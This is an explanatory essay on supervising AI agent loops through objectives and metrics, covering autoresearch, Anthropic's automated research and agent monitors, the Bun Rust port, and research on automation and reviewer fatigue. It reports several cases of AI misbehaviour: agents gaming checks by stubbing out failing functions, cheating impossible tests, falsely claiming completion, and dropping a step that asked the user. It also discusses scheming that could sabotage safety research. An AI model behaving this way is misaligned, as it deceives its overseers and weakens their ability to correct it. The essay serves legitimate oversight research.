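# Human Oversight of AI Through Objectives and Metrics

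## From doing the work to setting its objectives

Human oversight of AI is how people direct, check and correct what AI systems do. Until recently, that mostly meant reading the output. A person asked for some code or a summary, looked it over, and used it or threw it away. AI agents are programs that let a language model act by editing files, running code and reading the results. An agent can now propose a change to a piece of software, test it, keep the change if a score improves, and repeat the process hundreds of times without anyone approving the individual steps. Such a cycle is an AI-run loop, and its supervisor is the person who sets its objective and answers for its results. The supervisor's remaining jobs are to state the objective and its constraints, recognise when the score has stopped tracking what people want, and decide when to step in.

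### Goals, metrics and constraints

A pizza shop owner wants her customers to come back. This is her **intended goal**, what the people who start the work want from it, whether or not they have written it down. Her drivers need something more definite, so she tells them to deliver orders faster. This instruction is the **objective**. She scores progress with a **metric**, the average number of minutes between oven and doorstep. She can't measure during a shift whether a customer will return next month, so she uses delivery time as a **proxy**, a metric that stands in for a goal people can't measure directly. She also requires drivers to keep to the speed limit. This is a **constraint**, a condition the work must meet regardless of its effect on the metric. If she calls a driver mid-shift and sends him by another road, that is an **intervention**, a supervisor's act of pausing, redirecting,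 correcting or stopping the work.

Now suppose the drivers start tapping "delivered" as they turn into the customer's street. The average falls by two minutes, but no pizza arrives sooner. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means improving the metric in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is broader. It says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. This applies even when the drivers are honest. If they really do hurry, the average also falls, but at some point the seconds they save at the door stop bringing the shop repeat customers.

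### One file, one metric, five minutes

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, built what may be the simplest AI-run loop that does useful research. His *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an agent a small working setup for training a language model and lets it experiment overnight. The file prepare.py, which prepares the data and scores the result, stays fixed. The agent edits only train.py, which holds the model and the training procedure. The person edits only program.md, a page of plain-English instructions for the agent.

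The metric is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. A lower number means better prediction. Karpathy chose it because it does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent can redesign the model and the results remain comparable.

1. The agent reads program.md and the results so far, and picks something to try.
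2. It edits train.py and saves the new version.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes, whatever the edit was.
4. It reads off the validation bits per byte.
5. If the number beats the best so far, the edit stays and the next experiment builds on it. If not, the agent reverts to the previous version. Either way it goes back to the first step.

Hill-climbing means trying changes repeatedly and keeping those that improve the metric. Each run takes five minutes, so Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 overnight.

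The five-minute limit makes experiments comparable, but it also affects which changes count as improvements, since the loop finds the best model for that machine in that time. An engineer who tried the program and wrote about it for O'Reilly found that the largest single improvement came from halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), because smaller batches fit more adjustments into five minutes. A month earlier, Karpathy had doubled the batch size while tuning a larger model by hand for a run of about three hours, and training got faster. The two setups differ in other ways, so neither result refutes the other. Still, the five-minute score is a proxy for how well a training recipe will do in a longer run, and the best batch size could plausibly differ between the two.

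### What the first run found

Karpathy announced his own results on X. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. The 11% figure matches Karpathy's own *Leaderboard*, where he logs record times for nanochat, his open code for training small chat models. The record is for "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. On 9 March 2026 it fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which is 10.9% less time.

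The 700 and the 20 do not appear in that log and rest on his post. Karpathy also credits "a private version of autoresearch", so the public program is a close relative of the one that set the record. (At the public version's pace, 700 experiments would take about 58 hours, so either the private one ran a little faster or "two days" is loose.)

The agent was lowering the validation loss of a 12-layer model, not the hours of training. Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer model and turned the improvement into shorter training himself. With a better recipe, the larger model needed less text to pass GPT-2, so he trained it on 8.7 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, down from 9.5 in the previous record. He repeated the run five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, comfortably above the required 0.2565. Based on that score alone, he could have cut training further, but he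 held back because the validation loss, 0.71808, was only just below the previous record's 0.71854. The larger model's CORE score served as a rough held-out test, which is an evaluation kept from the system being optimised and used to check whether its gains are real, and the agent's gains passed it.

According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which retells the X post, Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking research. They included adding a missing multiplier, whose absence had left the model's attention too diffuse, and applying regularisation (a standard guard against overfitting) to a component that had none. One row higher in the records, Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, lists a drop from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in early March from switching to a different training dataset, more than twice the saving from the agent's improvements. A human contributor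 found that dataset after Karpathy had tried several others without success. An agent under the public version's rules could not have made the switch, because it may not edit the file that contains the data preparation.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. According to Kahn, he answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his system uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet. Both sides have a point about novelty, but Karpathy's reply matters more for oversight, because someone who gives an agent a file of code to edit can't know in advance everything it might produce, as they could with a search program limited to a list of permitted settings.

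It is less clear whether agents use that freedom. When the company Intology ran autoresearch and two commercial coding agents on *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test based on human progress in training a small model quickly, the agents recovered 9.3% of what people had achieved and used most of their computing power to adjust settings. Agents have been improving quickly, so later ones may well recover more. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists the nanochat speed-up among "anecdotes" of autonomous contributions, which seems about right for a single run on a small model.

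### What the person still does

Karpathy describes the researcher as no longer editing the Python files and instead programming program.md. In that file, the researcher states the objective, what the agent must leave alone, and when it should stop and report. The most important constraint protects the scoring code, because an agent that could edit prepare.py could improve its score by changing the test. The published instructions tell the agent not to modify the file, but Karpathy describes no mechanism that would prevent it from doing so.

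Other users have added checks. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the software his company uses to fill web page templates with data. According to the programmer Simon Willison, about 120 experiments produced 93 accepted changes and made Liquid 53% faster at its main job, with 974 unit tests as the check. Tests like these can serve as a gate, which rejects any result that fails, however high its score. For example, a gate can reject a change that makes a template engine twice as fast but garbles the page.

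Constraints that nobody writes down are easy to lose. The engineer who wrote for O'Reilly also had agents improve 15 sets of reusable instructions for a coding assistant. Thirteen came back improved, but three of those had also got worse in ways that only a manual read revealed. In one, the agent had deleted a step that paused to ask the user a question. The file didn't explain why the step was needed, and the agent treated it as needless friction.

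The second job is recognising a wrong metric, and nanochat's log has a mild example. When the training dataset changed in March, validation bits per byte fell from 0.746 to 0.719, by far the largest drop in the table. Karpathy noted that the figure was no longer comparable with earlier ones, because the text being predicted had also changed. The column kept the same name, and its new values looked plausible. CORE has a different weakness, which is noise. Seven runs of the same command scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three of them fell short of GPT-2. A loop that kept a change after one lucky CORE score would often keep a change that made no improvement.

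The O'Reilly engineer had a worse problem. Of 40 overnight experiments, the agent kept nine and discarded 28, and three crashed. Validation loss improved by 5.9%. But a linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, had been changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent compared saved versions of the code but never checked what ran, so it kept proposing ideas and logging results for experiments that differed from its records. The fault triggered no crash or alert. The engineer noticed it only because experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping, which prompted a look through the logs. By the engineer's estimate, the fault wasted about four hours of computing. If the scores had kept improving, it might have wasted much more.

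That episode also involved the third job, deciding when to intervene, and the decision came late because the person was asleep. Someone also has to decide at the end of a run whether to accept what the loop has produced. Karpathy does not accept every faster recipe into nanochat. He weighs the gain against how much a change bloats the code and how esoteric it looks, and he wants it to work for models of other sizes as well. These criteria are part of the intended goal, but validation bits per byte doesn't measure them, and they affect the result only because a person reads the changes before merging them.

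### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation distinguish three positions for a human supervisor. A person **in the loop** approves each step before it takes effect. A person **on the loop** lets the steps go ahead, watches, and handles exceptions. A person **over the loop** sets the objectives beforehand and reviews the results in aggregate. Debates over autonomous weapons made the first two terms common. The third is newer, and writers use it less consistently.

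In autoresearch, being in the loop would mean approving some 700 edits, one every few minutes for two days and nights. Karpathy tells users to "disable all permissions" before they start, apparently meaning a coding agent's approval prompts, so his default rules out approving each edit. Someone on the loop would watch the log and step in if something crashed or a number looked odd. Someone over the loop would go to bed and read the log in the morning. One supervisor can move between these positions in a single project, as Karpathy did when he spent two days over the loop and then examined the resulting recipe closely enough to run his five checks.

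The arrangement is much older than language models. In the 1960s, the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied how people operate robot arms at a distance. When the signal was delayed, as it would be to the Moon, an operator had to move the arm a little, wait for the picture to catch up, and move it again. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed sending the machine a short-term goal and letting a computer at the far end carry it out, which they called supervisory control. Sheridan later listed the supervisor's tasks as planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. The three jobs of an AI-run loop fit fairly well within that list. The main difference is that Sheridan's operators could usually see where the arm was, whereas the supervisor of an AI-run loop sees a metric and whatever the agent wrote in its log.

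In nanochat, a mistake wastes some GPU time. Karpathy expects every leading AI laboratory to run loops like this on its own models, with people contributing "(optionally)" at the edges, and mistakes there would be much more serious. They would be even more serious in safety research. An automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes and runs experiments on how to make AI systems safer, also needs a metric. If that metric rises while the systems get no safer, people may rely on it when deciding to release a system.

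People disagree about whether it is enough for humans to set objectives, read metrics and keep the power to step in. Some think it is, at least where results are easy to measure. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy thinks researchers in those areas should take themselves out of the loop. Opponents hold that objectives and scores leave out too much of what agents do on the way to a result. A third group asks why people should keep choosing the objectives at all if AI systems become better at it.

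## The case for setting objectives and leaving the work to AI

Karpathy tuned his GPT-2 training setup by hand for months before giving it to an agent. The Decoder reports that in one night of automated search, the agent found adjustments he had overlooked. Some of them interacted, so a person changing one setting at a time could easily miss the combination.

Karpathy's advice to other researchers is "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". One reason is that an agent that waits for someone to prompt the next step does nothing while that person sleeps. At autoresearch's pace of 12 experiments an hour, a supervisor who approved each one during an eight-hour day would get through 96, while the same machine left alone could run 288 in 24 hours. Karpathy also thinks researchers at the big laboratories trust their intuition too much. Where an objective metric exists, the agent can try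 every idea and keep the ones that score well, so nobody has to rely on intuition.

He limits the argument to work of that kind. Models keep improving at coding and other tasks with results that are easy to check, but he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to other work. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says. His own example is close to the most favourable case, since a training run produces a score in five minutes and nobody disputes that a lower loss is better. There is no comparable score for how wise a chatbot's advice is.

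### From writing code to choosing what to build

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, extends the argument from one researcher to a whole company. Anthropic makes the Claude models and uses them to build their successors. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began pasting in snippets from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

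The essay compares giving AI objectives with how an engineer's job changes with seniority. A beginner gets a task, like fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a problem, such as a network that slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic thinks Claude can now do much of the experienced engineer's kind of work, so people supply the goal but no longer the method. Claude is still much weaker at choosing the goals.

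A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two or three days. Nobody had to tell Claude how to find the cause, and anyone could check the result by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

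By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic also runs a test that closely resembles Karpathy's loop. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Speed is the metric, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

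Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful because they all had the same task. In under a year, Claude's result rose from slightly below the human benchmark to 13 times the benchmark.

People still choose which problems to work on, and an obvious objection is that this choice is the part that matters. Anthropic replies that big new ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. So even if Claude never develops good research judgement, each person can spend nearly all their time setting direction and steer far more work than before. This seems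 to me the strongest version of the view, because it doesn't require AI systems to have that judgement.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

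*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If the grading stayed consistent, the rise is more believable than the 26% itself, because a lenient grader would inflate every month's figure. The index measures who does the work, so a badly chosen experiment counts as much as a good one.

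All of these figures, from the merged code to the index, come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Outsiders may eventually be able to check them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees.

Estimates of the productivity gain are smaller when they measure something closer to what people care about. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Surveys like this are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey,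 from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the eightfold figure to estimate the change in a researcher's total output. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled it. He had to assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

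Doubling each researcher's output might not double the pace of AI progress, because experiments also need computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. People are a bottleneck, but removing them from one part of the work has so far brought a smaller gain than the coding figures suggest.

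### Why review becomes the limit

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, explains much of the gap. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a software project takes 100 hours, 60 for writing code and 40 for reviewing it. If an agent writes the code 50 times faster, the writing takes 1.2 hours but the review still takes 40, so the whole project is only about 2.4 times faster. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. If the team combined the 50-fold speedup in writing with half as much time spent on review, the project would be 4.7 times faster.

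The example understates the review needed, because a team with a fast agent usually writes more code. If the team writes eight times as much code and reviews it as carefully as before, it needs 320 hours of review. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there. To go faster, a team has to read less of the code, find a quicker way to check it, or let AI check it.

Anthropic has partly automated the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would also have missed about two thirds of them.

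Anthropic supervises its agents in a similar way. About 30,000 of them work on its main internal platform at any time, and an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system reads the transcripts afterwards, and human reviewers depend on the software to choose the right ones for them to read. Mint says the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

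In *Own the Outer Loop*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) accepts that agents can ship more than people can review, and divides the work between them. Agents investigate, write and test, while people set the constraints, sample the output, keep an audit trail and decide whether to ship. He insists that someone must be able to explain what changed, why it was safe and what happens if it goes wrong. This requires much more of the supervisor than watching a score. Supervisors may also have to answer for code they haven't read, and Osmani proposes that they rely on evidence such as tests and logs.

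### A million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and he was tired of the crashes and leaks that resulted. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such problems before the program can run. He estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to move Bun's more than half a million lines of Zig to Rust.

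*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did the rewrite in 11 days in May, adding just over a million lines of code. At API prices, the work would have cost around $165,000. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

The port had an unusually good criterion for success. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux suite had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Willison calls this a conformance suite, a set of tests that defines how a program should behave regardless of the language it is written in.

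Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and had it write the results down as a guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one Claude wrote the Rust, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the fixes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Up to about 64 Claudes worked at once, first translating the files, then clearing about 16,000 compiler errors, then fixing failed tests.

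For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched these loops, read their output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When he wanted all the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This lowered the error count without fixing the functions. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions eventually, but he caught the problem sooner because he was reading the output.

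Before merging, Sumner checked that the whole suite passed on every platform and that the tests were really running, with none skipped or deleted. The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, where something that had worked before no longer did. The team has since fixed them all.

One bug came from a placeholder value. The Zig code stored long file names in blocks of up to 2,048, but the Rust port used 64 as a temporary block size and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit and crashed, but evidently none of the tests reached it. Another bug came from a check that looks the same in both languages, though Rust leaves the code inside it out of release builds and Zig always runs it. That code also did necessary work, so a page-reloading feature broke for some users but still worked in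 debug builds.

Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects to relying on the tests at all. If they caught everything, he asks, why did the Zig version have so many bugs? A test suite that missed bugs in the old code can miss them in the new code too. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, so he is not neutral, but his argument holds regardless.

He goes too far in calling the new code unreviewed, since two Claude reviewers checked every line and Sumner read a lot of it himself. The port was also meant only to behave like the old version, and tests are much better evidence of that than of the absence of bugs. Sumner was relying on Rust's compiler to catch memory errors that the tests had missed, but about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler permits operations it can't verify.

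The results so far favour Sumner. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison checked his own copy and found the new version in it. A stable release of Bun followed in the summer. Willison also quotes the developer Paul Dix, who says the achievement wasn't trivial, even with an old version to compare against. Dix thinks AI can produce very complex software "if you can build a verification system and give proper direction".

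### What has to be true for this to work

Dix's view holds only if the metric is good, failures show up in it, and people can correct them in time. Meeting these conditions takes a lot of human work.

Bun began with a good criterion because its developers had spent years writing tests, and a working program already showed the right behaviour. A team building something new has neither. It can write tests first, but then it has to decide what the program should do in cases nobody has met yet. Much of the effort then moves from writing the product to writing its tests, which may still be worthwhile if the tests take less work to write than the code.

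Compiler errors or failed tests revealed most failures in the port, but users or developers had to find the 19 regressions by other means. More tests would help with mistakes like these. Anthropic is less sure about AI systems that build their successors. It warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour at odds with their developers' intentions, could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, and that people might be unable to build the tools needed to detect this.

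Sumner had time to correct mistakes because he didn't release the code as soon as he merged it. Early users could try the Rust version for weeks before the stable release, and a faulty JavaScript tool can be patched. He also knew the original program well enough to recognise when its translation looked wrong. People may find it harder to keep that knowledge as they do less of the work. One employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A supervisor in that position can still stop the agents, but would have trouble telling them what to do differently.

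## The case that watching objectives and scores is not enough

When the Rust version of Bun had bugs that the tests missed, users ran into them and the developers fixed them. Safety researchers can't rely on catching mistakes after release, because if they wrongly conclude that a new AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only through the harm they were trying to prevent.

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute build their argument on this difference in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They examine a plan in which today's agents help to establish that the next, more capable generation is safe. That generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time. An obvious worry is that an agent could sabotage the research by scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden aim. Bowkis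 and colleagues argue that the plan can fail even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

### How honest agents could mislead

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next agent is to be scheming. A low estimate is useful only if it is accurate.
2. Some of the work is hard to check. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task, because experts can agree on whether it succeeded. Deciding what the experiment implies is a fuzzy task, which has no clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well (anyone can tell whether a photo contains a bus), but on others their judgement is systematically wrong.
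3. A safety assessment can't avoid those harder tasks. Researchers can't give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use proxies, such as its answers on an honesty test, and judge how much these reveal. Then they have to combine many such results into one estimate.
4. Agents that learn from flawed human judgement repeat its errors, and reviewers with the same blind spots let them through.
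5. Nobody can safely wait for experience to correct the errors. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and it took an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to make them give it up. Physics could afford the wait. A developer who trusts an overoptimistic assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw.

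So agents would have to do this work reliably the first time, and they can't learn to do that from human approval, because people approve some wrong answers.

The assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers start by giving the agent a 50% chance of scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming double ten times, to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if the shared theory means the ten papers provide no more evidence than one, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is 33%. A supervisor who only counted favourable results could not distinguish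 these cases.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents will make the problem worse. If agents learn to please reviewers, their remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model share their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Some of their mistakes won't look like human ones. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

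This comparison has less evidence behind it than the rest of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues point out that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but they include only the cases evaluators caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch for now. Their prediction that agents' errors will become harder to spot than human ones is plausible, but they report no experiment that tests it.

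They see two main ways to train agents for this work and think neither is ready. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but checking this would require judging the harder task. Or they could split the harder task into parts for people to judge. Some parts would still need difficult judgements, and someone would have to combine them without counting the same evidence twice.

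### The job that automation leaves behind

Bowkis and colleagues mostly take people's judgement as given. According to an older argument, automation makes that judgement worse. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who supervised automated factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

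When an operator has to take over from an automated system, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had less practice. An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand makes a few moves and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a beginner keeps overshooting and correcting. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time just watching may perform like the beginner.

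Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Bun may be in that position now, since a developer who joins today and only directs agents is unlikely to learn the code as well as Sumner did.

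Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Some plants required operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has "an impossible task", because it is unclear how they could tell which decisions to accept.

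Not all of this applies to an AI-run loop. Unlike a pilot in flight, someone running autoresearch can stop the system and spend the morning reading the log. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. The loss of practice is harder to avoid. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

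### A trial with 52 programmers

AI help might also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The result was unfavorable to Anthropic's product, even though Tamkin works at the company and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

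Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled any that were missing. Everyone could search the web. Half the participants, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI.

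The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). The paper reports this as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% and 67%, although its chart shows the second figure nearer 65%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find an error and explain it. Supervisors of coding agents especially need that skill. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.39).

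Programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for those who had it, and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned. Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and were also the slowest. But seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who chose to ask conceptual questions.

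The trial covered one library, Trio, in about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show what people would remember a year later. None of the participants needed Trio for their job. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's description of them as "mostly junior". Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, because people do even less of the work when using agents, but they didn't test any. They also measured how well people learned something new, while Bainbridge was mainly worried about experts losing skills they already had. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether an experienced engineer who delegates for a year forgets how to debug.

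Later work mostly points the same way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except among those on the rosters of elite contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled studies measure learning in small groups, while the data on everyday AI use covers many people but doesn't record what they learn.

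### When tired approvals become training data

Even a skilled supervisor may stop checking what an agent does. Many coding agents ask permission before they act, and one session can involve hundreds of requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the resulting fatigue could make future agents harder to oversee.

1. An agent produces more plans, logs and requests than its supervisor can examine.
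2. The supervisor tires and approves them with less scrutiny.
3. The developer counts each approval as a success and trains the agent on it.
4. The agent learns to produce whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
5. These are even easier to approve without thinking, so scrutiny falls further.

Here, approval is a proxy for careful agreement, and the loop could start even if no developer wants supervisors to be careless. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop and don't test it.

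The best evidence indicates that reviewers scrutinize AI's work less over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

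The reviewers may have had good reason to be more lenient with the agents. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved, and better code gets more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against this explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

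In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts or skipped reviews when they were short of time. Others switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. The reports don't show how often people use that setting without trouble, so they can't establish how risky it is.

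The evidence for the later steps is weaker. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues note that they often judge deployed agents by how frequently users reject the agents' work. But that doesn't establish that a tired user's click on a permission prompt ends up in the training data. Research also shows that users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, and that some people take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Training agents on users' approval could plausibly reward flattery, fluent writing and citations too. It is still conjecture that agents learn to exploit their supervisors' fatigue, or that the cycle reinforces itself.

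Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from other AI models. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason to doubt that people will keep correcting the models. This shift would also weaken the loop they describe, because a tired person's approval would have less influence on training.

### Guiding the research along the way

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many ways to keep supervisors alert. For instance, a supervisor could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or regularly do some of the work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

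Another proposal, for human-guided research, would have people steer the agents' research while it is under way, as well as check the end product. This matters most when the research has a general direction but no fixed goal. In autoresearch, an agent has a defined goal, and each experiment ends with a score. But a safety researcher may start with only a sense that a model is behaving oddly, and no score shows whether an agent is getting closer to the reason. The agent may follow several ideas at once, each of which leads to more, and one early error can invalidate everything that depends on it. Someone who reads only the final report won't know which ideas the agent abandoned, or why.

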